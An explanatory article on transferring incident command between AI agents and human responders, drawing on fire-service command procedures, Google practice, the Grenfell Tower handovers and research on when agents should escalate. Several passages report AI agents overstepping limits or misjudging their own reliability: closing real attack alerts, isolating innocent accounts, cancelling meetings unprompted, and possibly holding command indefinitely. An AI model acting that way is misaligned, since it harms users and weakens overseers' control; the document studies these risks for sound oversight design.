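# Handing over authority between AI agents and human responders in a crisis

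## Background: incidents, command and AI agents that respond

An incident is a period in which a service or situation is failing, or is about to fail, and somebody has to respond. Examples include a warehouse fire and a payment system that has started to reject cards. Companies that run large computer services keep engineers on call day and night for incidents. Many now also run AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing tools and acting. The agent typically starts first, since the person on call may be asleep. When a person joins, the two have to establish what the agent has found and done, and which of them decides what happens next. Fire services, hospitals and power plants have worked on handovers between people for decades, but handovers between people and AI agents are only a few years old.

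Somarouthu, who works on the servers behind Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro, describes one such incident in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because one of Kiro's language models had begun to stall partway through its answers. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent on it. The agent measured the damage, classified the fault and tested rival explanations. Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, the ticket contained a diagnosis and a recommended next step. The diagnosis was that a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity was silently stalling the streams and affecting customers, and that the evidence had ruled out everything else. The on-call engineer read this and replied with a one-sentence instruction along the lines of "file the escalation". The account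 comes from the company that sells the tool and describes a case that went well.

The engineer in this story is a responder, a person who works on the incident. A bigger incident would have several responders and an incident commander, the one person (or, lately, agent) who directs the response at a given moment. The title "incident commander" comes from the Incident Command System that American emergency services use. At 2:46 on a Sunday, the engineer was the commander without anyone having to announce it.

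The agent had read access to logs, routing records and past tickets, and 96.9% of its tool calls only queried them. It had no write access (permission to make changes) to the production systems, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. Somarouthu also mentions a rule the team added after correcting the agent, which says it must never resolve a ticket or change a ticket's severity because "only humans do that". The agent could probably have closed the ticket, since the team would hardly have needed the rule otherwise, but it had no authority to do so. Authority is the recognised right to decide and act, which is separate from the ability to act. A good deal of trouble in incidents comes from people or agents who have one without the other.

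Escalation, finally, is an agent's decision to bring in a person instead of acting on its own judgment. (Somarouthu's team uses the word for filing a ticket with another team.) In an example from Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the company's model Claude watches the alert channels for the systems that build and test the company's code. Claude checks each relevant alert against criteria in a file and decides whether to page the engineer on call or leave the alert until morning.

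### What a handoff moves

A handoff can move information, authority and responsibility, where responsibility means the duty to see the incident through and to answer for how it ends. Often these don't all move at once, though people tend to speak of "handing over" as if they did.

At 2:46 on the Kiro night, the agent gave the engineer only information. The engineer already had authority over the production systems and was answerable for them, even while asleep. The engineer's one-sentence reply then gave the agent authority to take the next step, but the engineer remained answerable for the result.

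Somebody could truthfully describe a handoff as complete even if it transferred only authority or only responsibility. Suppose a company sets up its agent to lose its credentials the moment a person logs in. The person then has the authority to restart any server but doesn't know which ones the agent restarted five minutes ago. Or suppose the agent keeps its credentials overnight under a policy that another team wrote. The engineer on call is then responsible for the outage, but the other team's policy determines what gets changed.

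The direction of a handover also matters. An agent that pages an engineer hands over to a person. An engineer who reads the diagnosis, approves a repair and goes back to bed hands over to an agent. This second kind of handover gets much less attention, although on the Kiro night it followed the first almost at once. Agents also hand over to each other. In October, *Groundcover lets Claude and Codex hand production investigations to its own agent* (Riley, 2026) described general coding agents passing an investigation to a specialised one. A month later, *Virtana launches AI agent war room for IT incidents* (Sugue, 2026) described a system that recruits agents from several vendors' platforms into one incident. Agents responding to cyberattacks can also be organised in a hierarchy. *BreachRx launches AI incident command center to handle multiple simultaneous attacks* (SC Media, 2026) describes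 an orchestration agent named Maestro that manages other agents, which assess severity, work out what the company must disclose to regulators, and draft the reports.

### How much agents do, and on what evidence

The best overview of the research is a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. ("AIOps" is the industry's term for using machine learning to run computer services.) They searched the main computer science libraries and preprint servers up to August 2026 and excluded anything that was only marketing. They kept papers that describe either a reproducible method or an industrial system in enough detail, and that also report an evaluation or a design framework. From these papers, they audited 22 systems built on language models.

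The audit is useful because its authority scores, which run from L0 to L4, are based on the strongest thing each system did under test without a new human decision, regardless of what its designers intended. A system of nine cooperating models whose final output is a recommendation therefore still counts as an adviser.

| Level | What the system may do | What the person does | Systems in the audit |
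|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score or rank supplied data | Interprets and acts | 0 |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, explain, recommend | Selects evidence and executes | 14 |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose its own queries, step after step | Approves conclusions and every change | 6 |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare or carry out a bounded action after explicit approval | Authorises each action | 0 |
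| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out pre-approved, reversible actions | Sets policy and reviews exceptions | 2 |

Kiro's agent, which is not among the 22, would sit at about L2.

Zhao and colleagues graded the evidence separately, from E0 to E4. E0 is a concept that nobody has tested, and they left such systems out of the audit. E1 is a benchmark, including tests in which researchers inject faults into a practice system. E2 is an offline replay of real past incidents, which makes the cases realistic but benefits from hindsight. E3 is a deployment or user study, which shows that people use the system but not that outages got shorter. E4 is a forward-looking comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm, and it is the only grade that shows outages got shorter. Each grade applies only to the part that was tested, so running a data collector in production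 doesn't raise the grade of a diagnosis that researchers checked only offline.

Twelve of the 22 systems reached E3, mostly for advice or investigation. Neither of the two systems with write access has E4 evidence. One, Nissist, works from troubleshooting guides. It carries out the actions its software supports and passes the rest to the engineer on call. Its evidence is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, undoes its own failed repairs, and its designers guarantee, under certain conditions, that an attempt will not leave the system worse off. Its evidence comes from interactive benchmarks, so it is rated E1.

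One condition of that guarantee is "writer exclusivity", which means that nobody else changes the system while STRATUS is working. A responder who joins halfway through and restarts something would presumably break this condition. So the strongest safety property in the audit seems to hold only as long as human responders make no changes themselves.

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found in their survey is for Narya, an older system that is not built on a language model. Narya predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines, and its operators compared outcomes in production over fifteen months. They could do this because Narya has a short list of permitted actions. Zhao and colleagues argue that evidence gets thinner as an agent's authority rises because measuring what its actions do to a live service requires letting it act on one.

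Diagnosis is further along, though it is less reliable than a tidy brief on a ticket suggests. On OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 failures with every causal step labelled, agents named the right service 76.0% of the time, gave a correct causal path 61.5% of the time, and found the complete set of root causes only 20.7% of the time. Newer models may well do better. But a responder who reads "the fault is in the payment service" is reading the part of the diagnosis that agents get right most often, and the repair may depend on the causal path and the full set of root causes.

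The audit covers only published research and deliberately excludes commercial products documented only by a press release. The "two of 22" figure is a count of papers, so it doesn't measure how many companies have given an agent write access this year.

### Agents in the commander's seat

The companies selling these products describe them as much more than copilots. The monitoring company Datadog expanded its agent, Bits AI, on 30 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Datadog Expands Bits AI, Adds AI Control Plane as Shares Rise 3.22%*, 2026). According to Lagonsin's *Datadog gives Bits AI autonomy & adds control plane* (2026), the agent can now go from the first alert through investigation and repair to recovery without a person managing each step. Engineers set the limits, review what it did and answer requests that still need them. Datadog's technology chief calls this "fully autonomous".

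NeuBird, a smaller company, introduced a product named NeuBird Incident Command at Amazon's re:Invent conference that same week. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that the product makes the company's agent the incident commander and brings people in when it needs their judgment. The report relies on claims that NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, made in an interview with a paid media partner of the conference. He said that some customers had been getting millions of alerts a day, and that one ran a 900-person chat channel just to sort incidents. He also said that the agent can find a security flaw, build the patch and help roll it out, under the customer's "approvals and gates", in milliseconds to seconds. Since no person can approve a patch in milliseconds, either the customer gives approval in advance, as a policy, or the figure leaves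 out the wait for it. Who is in command depends on which of these is true.

NeuBird advertises approval gates that a customer can set anywhere "from Suggest to Recommend to Act". In August it published a four-level scheme for moving agents from read-only work to autonomous action, which Lagonsin (2026) covers in *NeuBird AI sets trust model for production AI agents*. Microsoft's agent for its Azure cloud either proposes fixes or resolves incidents by itself, depending on its "run mode", according to Microsoft's *Incident response*. At both companies, write access is a setting that the customer can change. Salesforce's incident team had found it unsustainable to have people piece together scattered data by hand under time pressure. *How Agentforce Enabled Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time* describes the company's multi-agent system, whose name, Incident Command Deputy,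 suggests a subordinate role.

None of this is supported by E4 evidence. The closest available evidence is figures like the one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, whose customers and partners reported up to 75% lower recovery times during the preview of its DevOps Agent. That is a best case, so it might be true of some customers but is little guide to the typical one. It also doesn't include a count of the repairs that made things worse.

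### The case for agents as first responders

Vendors mostly argue that there are too many alerts and too few engineers. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues instead that on-call practices exist to ration human attention. Teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers unnecessarily, write runbooks so that a tired non-expert can follow an expert's steps, and keep a rota to share the burden. Tane thinks these practices made sense when only a person could look at the data and decide that nothing was seriously wrong, but that this constraint is gone. He adds that agents now write most of the code, production changes constantly, and how fast a team can ship depends on how fast a human can work out what broke.

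So he would put the agents on call and "give them a tool to page a human". Thousands of lightweight checks raise issues, including faint ones that no team would wake anybody for. An agent sorts each issue and closes false alarms with its reasoning attached. If the issue is real, the agent investigates several hypotheses in parallel. If it can fix the fault, it runs an automation or writes a code change for an engineer to accept or reject. If it can't, it pages an engineer and provides the evidence it has gathered.

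Tane is building a company on this idea, but he expects most teams to refuse it and names trust as the obstacle. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a podcast episode from late November, Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, said he would give an agent the pager today but wouldn't have six months earlier. He still wants a person to approve anything that reaches production. The host, Darin Pope, doubted that agents would ship fixes with no human involved in the next few years, though Datadog announced something close to that five days later.

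Tane's scheme contains both kinds of authority, but he discusses the difference only briefly. The engineer still decides when the agent writes a code change and waits, but the agent itself decides to run an automation, and in that case a person hears about the incident only if the agent concludes that it is stuck. In a reply, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the engineer Lorin Hochstein worries that an agent might not conclude that it is stuck and might keep trying repairs that make the outage worse.

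Tane suggests a modest trial for teams that want to start. The team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access to the logs and the record of recent deployments, and has it post its findings before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers concluded anything that the agent hadn't. This is a good test and takes little effort. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, it would be E3 evidence for an L2 system. A team whose agent passed would know that it investigates about as well as the engineers do on one noisy alert, but not yet what happens when the agent can change things.

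## How emergency services and on-call teams transfer command

An AI agent that can change a system may already be directing the response when a person joins, and that person then needs a way to take command from it. American fire services wrote a procedure for transferring command between people decades ago, and Google and other software companies later adapted it.

### The Incident Command System

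In 1970, fires in California burned more than half a million acres in 13 days, killed 16 people and destroyed 700 buildings. The agencies fighting them cooperated as well as they could, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, but they had trouble communicating and coordinating. Congress paid for research into something better, and in 1972 state and local fire agencies joined the U.S. Forest Service in a programme named FIRESCOPE. Its main product was the Incident Command System (ICS). The agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976, and the Los Angeles Fire Department adopted the system two years later. (Google's *Incident Response* dates ICS to 1968, before the fires that prompted it.)

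The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System* lists what went wrong before ICS. Too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies used different words for the same things, and lines of authority were unclear. The worst problem was probably that nobody had clearly stated the objectives. Under ICS, one incident commander at a time sets the objectives. Each responder reports to one supervisor, so nobody receives conflicting orders, and each supervisor oversees at most about five people.

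A single commander is harder to arrange when several agencies share an incident. At a chemical plant fire, the fire service can't give orders to the police or the environmental regulator. ICS then allows a unified command, in which the agencies' commanders agree on one set of objectives, strategy and priorities, as the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Incident Command System* explains. Each responder still has only one supervisor, a rule confusingly known as "unity of command". A company and its cloud provider are in a similar position when an outage affects both.

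### FEMA's five steps

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches ICS across the United States. Its training sheet *Transfer of Command* tells trainees to expect command to change hands as an incident grows, and says this does not reflect on the current commander's competence. That reassurance is useful because a commander who takes relief as criticism is likely to ask for it late. FEMA then gives five steps for taking over an incident already under way.

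The incoming commander starts by assessing the situation in person with the existing commander, if at all possible. This lets them find out where they disagree and keeps the incoming commander from adopting mistakes in a description they haven't checked.

Next, the existing commander briefs the new one, preferably face to face. FEMA lists eleven subjects to cover, including what has happened, the current plan, who is doing what, which resources are on order, what the incident could turn into, and how much authority the agency has delegated. A commander who doesn't know that three more fire engines are on their way, for example, may order them again. ICS Form 201, a standard form for the briefing, has space for the objectives, a sketch map, current actions, the organisation of the response and a summary of resources. FEMA's *ICS Form 201, Incident Briefing Form* adds that responders must document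 whatever they share and be able to retrieve it easily, during and after the incident. The form describes the incident at the time somebody filled it in, so it goes out of date.

The third step, once the briefing is over, is for the incoming commander to choose a time for the transfer. The existing commander stays in charge until that time, so there is no gap when nobody is in command. Choosing the time also lets the incoming commander avoid taking over halfway through a dangerous manoeuvre.

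The fourth step is to notify agency headquarters, the senior staff and everyone working on the incident that command has changed. Otherwise some crews will keep reporting to the former commander and following that commander's orders. FEMA's online course page *Transfer of Command* tells responders to record the transfer as well as announce it.

Finally, the new commander may give the old one another assignment. This keeps first-hand knowledge at the scene, which helps when questions come up that the briefing didn't cover. FEMA adds that the former commander also gains experience by watching how the incident develops.

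The steps also explain why command doesn't change just because somebody more qualified turns up. A newly arrived fire chief may outrank the commander but knows less about this fire. If rank alone transferred command, the crews would be working for somebody who hadn't heard the plan, and they would have to keep track of who had arrived. The chief can take over, but only through a handoff. According to FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, the current command determines how the transfer takes place.

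### Google's version for computing outages

Google's *Managing Incidents* adapts ICS to computing with four main roles. The incident commander keeps the overall picture and assigns the work. The operations lead works on the system, and only the operations team should change it during the incident. Google illustrates this rule with an invented outage that a well-meaning engineer makes worse. A third person handles communication. The planning lead arranges handoffs, files bugs and tracks how the system differs from normal so that the team can restore it later. The commander holds any role they have not delegated.

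Google considers keeping a live incident document the commander's most important duty. Ideally, several people can edit the document at once. It serves much the same purpose as Form 201, except that responders update it throughout the incident. Most Google teams write it in Google Docs, but the team that runs Google Docs uses a different product so that it can still open the document when Google Docs is down.

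Google lets incident commanders hand over by phone or video call instead of in person, because the new commander is often in another country. Once the new commander is fully up to date, the outgoing one says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person firmly acknowledges it. The rest of the team then hears about the change. Asking a question works well because it calls for an answer, whereas people can miss "over to you" or take it to mean only the next task. If the line drops before the answer, the outgoing commander knows that the handoff hasn't happened.

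Google's *Incident Response* describes a real outage in which a more experienced engineer arrived partway through. At 6:41 a.m. Pacific time, the company's monitoring system paged Zara, an on-call engineer in London. Customers in Europe could no longer create clusters, the groups of machines that run their software. Zara declared an incident at 7:06 and became its commander by default.

Il-Seong, a senior engineer with many years of incident experience, reached the Seattle office at 8:45. Without taking command, he ruled out that day's software release as the cause, started a working document and suggested other teams for Zara to call in. By 9:10 a dozen people were in the incident's chat channel and communication was getting difficult. Command would normally have passed from London to Seattle at 10:00, but Zara decided to hand over early because Il-Seong knew the procedure better. He then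 made her operations lead, much as FEMA's fifth step recommends.

Waiting hurt the response. In its review, Google says that the first responders had been investigating separately without coordination, and that nobody set up a formal structure until Il-Seong did about two hours after the first page. Zara could have fixed this by offering him command at 8:45, without his having to seize it. Zara, the outgoing commander, also chose when to hand over, whereas FEMA's procedure leaves that choice to the incoming commander.

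Google says its system reduced the average time to recovery, but it doesn't publish figures or a comparison. The argument for the procedure therefore rests mostly on experience and on the errors each part seems designed to prevent.

### Command at Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, put transfers of command under far more pressure. It started in a fourth-floor kitchen shortly before 1 a.m. on 14 June 2017, spread into the building's cladding and enveloped the tower in under three hours. Seventy-two people died. The London Fire Brigade's handover policy is similar to FEMA's second step. It requires the incoming commander to find out from the outgoing one how the fire is developing, what resources are available, what crews are doing, how many people are trapped and what the rescue plan is.

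The standing advice to Grenfell Tower residents was to stay in their flats, on the assumption that the building would confine a fire to the flat where it began. The most important decision of the night was when to abandon that advice. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019), by its chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, examines each handover of command before Assistant Commissioner Andy Roe revoked the advice at 02:47. The times below come from the summary in volume 1 of the report, and other accounts differ by a few minutes.

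| Time | Change of command | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 01:50 | Watch Manager Dowden to Station Manager Walton | Any discussion of the fire's progress, calls from trapped residents or evacuation |
| 01:58 | Walton to Deputy Assistant Commissioner O'Loughlin | Any discussion of evacuation or of the number and source of those calls |
| 02:04 to 02:11 | Group Manager Welch also acts as commander, until O'Loughlin takes over from him | Any check on who was already in command |
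| 02:44 | O'Loughlin to Roe | The fact that two sources of information had been silent for 25 minutes |

Moore-Bick drew particular attention to how brief the first two handovers were. The strategy of rescuing people from particular flats had developed under O'Loughlin's predecessors, and he continued it when he took command, apparently without ever deciding to. He spent his time as commander building a command structure, which may have been correct under the brigade's policy, but he didn't know what was happening inside the building. He was completely surprised when a runner told him at 02:41 that as many as 58 adults and 16 children were trapped.

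The London Fire Brigade's *Grenfell Tower fire preliminary report* (2019) explains how the fire came to have two commanders. O'Loughlin's route took him past the tower, where he met the current commander and relieved him. Welch came from another direction and reached a command vehicle first. Somebody there told him he was the most senior officer present, and he took command on that basis, without a handoff. He believed he was relieving Loft, a station manager, but didn't check with him, and Loft had never been in command. Neither commander knew about the other, though by luck they gave no contradictory orders.

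Officers couldn't rely on the control room to tell them who was in command either. In *Record of Actions of Operational Personnel*, Roe (2017) describes phoning the control room from home at 01:36, when Dowden had been in command for over half an hour. The staff were taking an enormous number of calls and could not tell him who was in charge.

It's difficult to say how many lives better handovers would have saved. Moore-Bick had little doubt that fewer people would have died if the order to evacuate had come by 02:00. But the brigade had not trained its commanders to recognise when a tower needed evacuating or to organise an evacuation. Walton thought a full evacuation was practically impossible, so he might have made the same decision even after a perfect briefing. Roe had a clear strategy when he took command, and he changed the advice within three minutes despite an incomplete briefing.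 The commanders' beliefs about evacuation probably mattered at least as much as the information they gave each other.

The brigade already knew that frequent transfers were a risk. After a fire at Lakanal House killed six people in 2009, the coroner questioned a policy that tied the choice of commander closely to the number or type of fire engines attending. The policy meant that a fast-growing fire could have several commanders in quick succession. The brigade changed its thresholds to reduce the number of handovers, but command at Grenfell still changed hands three times in under an hour, and Welch's mistake came during that period. Officers did avoid an unnecessary transfer at about 01:40, when Dowden and the first station manager to arrive agreed that Dowden would stay in command for the moment while the station manager dealt with calls from trapped residents.

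The emergency services at the Grenfell Tower fire didn't coordinate well with each other either. The police declared a major incident at 01:26, the fire brigade at 02:06 and the ambulance service at 02:26, each without telling the other two. FireRescue1, an American trade publication, notes that they never set up a unified command. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no evidence that these coordination failures caused any death or injury.

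### The five steps with an agent as outgoing commander

At Google, the person who declares an incident usually becomes its commander and holds every role they haven't delegated. Under the same rule, an AI agent that declared an incident would start as commander, operations lead, communications lead and planner. A team that adopts Google's procedure for its agents should decide beforehand whether it wants this.

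Suppose an AI agent is handling a payment outage. It has rolled back one software release and is restarting servers in groups when the on-call engineer joins.

There is no scene to walk around, so the joint assessment needs a substitute. The engineer sees the payment system only through measurements, and the agent has chosen which ones to present. The engineer should therefore open the live data and check the agent's main claim against at least one reading the agent didn't select. The customer support team may also know something the agent doesn't. Similarly, O'Loughlin could have learned a great deal from his own control room, which was answering calls from trapped residents.

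Parts of the briefing carry over well to AI agents. An agent can log each command as it runs it, so the live incident document doesn't depend on a busy person finding time to type. It can also answer questions for as long as the engineer wants to ask them. But in a face-to-face briefing, the newcomer can notice hesitation, and the outgoing commander can see whether the newcomer is following. An agent's guess may read as smoothly as its best-supported finding, and the agent can't see that the engineer stopped reading after the first paragraph. To make up for some of this, the agent can mark which statements it has checked, and the engineer can type a short account of the situation for the agent to correct. If the agent keeps restarting servers during the briefing, it also has to update what it has already said.

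FEMA's way of choosing when to transfer command suits an agent better than what happened at Google, where Zara sensibly used her own judgment about when to give up command. An agent with the same discretion could stay in command by never deciding to leave. The engineer should be able to choose when to take over and, in an emergency, to do so immediately without a briefing. The engineer would then start out badly informed, but that may be worth it if the agent is making the outage worse.

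Logging in shouldn't count as taking over, because an engineer may only want to look. A company that removes its agent's credentials as soon as a person logs in makes the same mistake as Welch by treating arrival as a transfer of command. Google's question works here almost unchanged. The agent asks whether the engineer is now the incident commander, and remains in command until the engineer explicitly says yes, even if the message is marked "seen".

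Tools and other agents need to be notified of a change of command, as well as people. Firefighters can all hear a radio announcement, but a chat message that an agent has lost command will not stop a deployment tool from accepting that agent's instructions. Other agents working on the incident need to be told in a form that they will act on. The team should also have one place where anybody can look up the current commander, and it should be easier to reach than the control room was for Roe.

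Giving the former commander a new assignment is the easiest step to keep. Google's planning role would suit the agent, which should have a record of every change it made and can help undo them. This works only if the team keeps the agent's session open, or saves enough of it for the agent to continue. FEMA's other reason for the step is that the former commander gains experience, but an agent may learn nothing lasting from the rest of the incident unless somebody adds the lesson to its instructions, as Kiro's engineers did after correcting their agent.

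The engineer could instead make the agent the operations lead, as Il-Seong did with Zara. The agent would then keep its write access and make changes under the engineer's direction. But under Google's rule about who may change the system, the engineer would have to ask the agent to restart a server rather than do it by hand.

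## When an agent should hand over and when it should keep acting

The procedures that fire services and Google use for transferring command begin once a second person has arrived. At night, an on-call engineer usually joins only after being paged, increasingly by an AI agent. An agent that pages too readily wakes the engineer for faults it could have fixed, while one that pages too late hands over an outage that has grown, possibly because of its own repairs.

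### The threshold rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat the decision as a comparison of two costs. Asking a person costs an amount A, for the person's time and effort. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and W if it is wrong. An agent with a chance p of being right therefore expects to lose (1 − p) × W by acting, and it should ask whenever

A < (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p < 1 − A/W.

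The right-hand side is the threshold. If a wrong action does 100 units of harm and asking a person does 5, the threshold is 0.95, so the agent should act only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. The threshold rises as mistakes become more harmful and falls as interrupting people becomes more harmful.

All of this depends on the agent estimating p accurately. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. An agent that overrates itself by ten percentage points behaves as if its threshold were ten points lower. In the example, it would act when it was actually 85% likely to be right, accepting an expected loss of 15 to avoid a loss of 5.

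### What models do when they can ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions to find out where they put the threshold. The main tests covered hotel bookings, loan applications, film preferences and comments that people had rated as toxic or not. They used a fifth set, about whom a self-driving car should save, as a side check.

In the first turn of each test, the model saw a case and a hint about how predictable it was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then predicted what the person had decided. In the second turn, it chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate what they call each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

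These thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. (A figure over 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means roughly that the model would tend to ask even when it was almost certain.) Related models also differed a lot, with the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had not been told how serious a mistake would be. But a team that swaps one model for another could unintentionally change how often its engineers get paged.

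Without the hint, the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy, and they were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at about 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some of the comments.

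The researchers then told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
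| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it was also allowed to reason about them. Fine-tuning helped more. After training on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost, Qwen chose correctly almost 100% of the time, including on film preferences, which it had not been trained on.

But without the hint, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. So the training taught Qwen to apply the rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. Nobody gives an agent that figure during an outage either, but a team could supply something close to it from its own records, such as how often restarting a particular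 service has cleared a particular alert.

These were also static decisions, not incidents. A loan application doesn't get worse while the model waits for an answer. Each case had two possible answers and fixed, known costs, and the models are small or at least a generation old. The experiment is good evidence that models differ in how readily they ask and that their self-estimates need checking, but a team can't use it to set a threshold for a failing payment system.

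### Adding the cost of delay

In an outage, asking a person also delays the fix while they wake up, log in and understand what is happening. Suppose again, using invented numbers, that a wrong action costs 100 and asking costs 5, and that the outage costs 2 a minute until somebody fixes it. If the person needs ten minutes, asking costs 5 + (2 × 10) = 25, so the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.75. If they need only two minutes, asking costs 9 and the threshold is 0.91.

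Both figures hold only if the person always chooses the right action. If the person is right with probability h, asking can also lead to a wrong action, and the threshold becomes h − c/100, where c is the loss from asking.

| Time the person needs | Cost of asking | Threshold if the person is always right | Threshold if the person is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 9 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
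| 10 minutes | 25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 30 minutes | 65 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The result in the bottom row ought to make a reader uneasy: an agent with a 40% chance of being right should go ahead because the engineer would take half an hour. This result assumes that the agent must either act or wait, but usually it can also page the engineer early and keep investigating in the meantime. Suppose it pages at the start and has a proposed repair eight minutes later. The engineer has already been interrupted, and one who takes ten minutes to respond needs only two more, so the loss from asking now is 4 and the threshold is 0.96. With early paging, the agent loses much less by consulting a person when it has to decide, though paging early also wakes people for some faults that the agent would have fixed.

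A security simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured the tradeoff between speed and mistakes by running 73 attack cases through several policies. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. Under the automatic policy, the model could take two actions without a person. It isolated a suspect account or machine whenever it was at least 80% confident of an attack, and it closed alerts it judged harmless. It sent the rest to a person. That policy took a median of 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model closed some alerts about real attacks and no person was notified of them.

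About two of the 16 targets that the automatic policy isolated each day were innocent, including an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% still left 1.3 wrongful actions a day out of 14, an error rate of about 9%. A well-calibrated model would have had an error rate of at most 5%. The simulation covered only two days, so the rate is a rough estimate, but it is consistent with the overconfidence that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found.

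### Planning for a person who doesn't answer

An agent that hands a decision to a human may get no answer, for example because the on-call engineer sleeps through the page. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe worked on this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002) after their own agents had handled it badly. Their research group at the University of Southern California gave each member a software agent named Friday, which rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for presentations. In the first version, a Friday that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room.

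The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which the agent decided for itself. One agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The fixed time limit let agents make decisions they weren't good at whenever a user didn't answer.

Their solution was the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who holds a decision and for how long. They write H(5)A for a strategy in which the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. An incident team might give the on-call engineer ten minutes, then the backup engineer ten, and then pass the decision to the agent. The sequence can also include actions, marked D, that allow more time to decide, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes.

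To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues use the quality of each party's decisions, the chance that each will answer by a given time, the cost of waiting, and the cost and benefit of buying time. For a strategy that asks a person first and returns to the agent at time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ f(t) [Q_person − C(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] × [Q_agent − C(T)].

Here f(t) is how likely an answer is at each moment, F(T) is the chance of an answer by the deadline, Q is the quality of a decision and C is the loss caused by waiting. The first half covers cases in which the person answers in time, and the second covers cases in which the agent has to decide itself, having already incurred the loss from waiting.

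In the outage example, an agent that is 60% likely to be right expects to lose 40 by acting at once. If it pages an engineer and waits ten minutes, it loses 25 whether or not anybody answers, and expects to lose another 40 if nobody does. Paging first therefore has a lower expected loss only if the chance of an answer is above 62.5%. Under the simple threshold of 0.75, the agent would have paged first whatever the chance of an answer.

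Scerri and colleagues also worked out that an agent should take a decision back if the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgment over its own. If harm builds up at a steady rate and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any other, waiting longer never changes the calculation, and an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A deadline makes sense when harm accelerates or when continued silence suggests that the person is unlikely to answer soon. Both are common in incidents, since delay does more damage once queues overflow, and an engineer who hasn't answered three pages is probably asleep.

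Actions that buy time are perhaps the most useful part of the scheme for incidents. An agent might send customers to a healthy data centre, or pause new software releases, without attempting the repair. Suppose such a step costs 3 and cuts the cost of the outage from 2 to 0.5 a minute. Buying time and then asking the ten-minute engineer costs 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 instead of 25, and the threshold for attempting the repair alone goes back up to 0.87. The agent needs to know that the step is safe, but not what is wrong. Each extra delay still adds to the cost, and the later version of Friday could postpone a meeting at most three times.

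The users of that version could also forbid their agents to take particular actions in particular situations, even if the calculation recommended them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar rule for current agents, which must escalate if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a set budget. Escalating every irreversible action is cruder than using an expected-cost formula, but the formula can require a more accurate estimate of the agent's own reliability than any agent can give. For example, if deleting the wrong database costs 10,000, the ten-minute threshold becomes 0.9975, and the estimate would have to be accurate to a quarter of a percentage point.

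Ten people used the whole system, called the Electric Elves, from June to December 2000, and its agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the later version made sensible choices throughout. This is encouraging, but they built the system themselves, and mishandling a meeting does little harm. They also assumed that a user who answered would be right.

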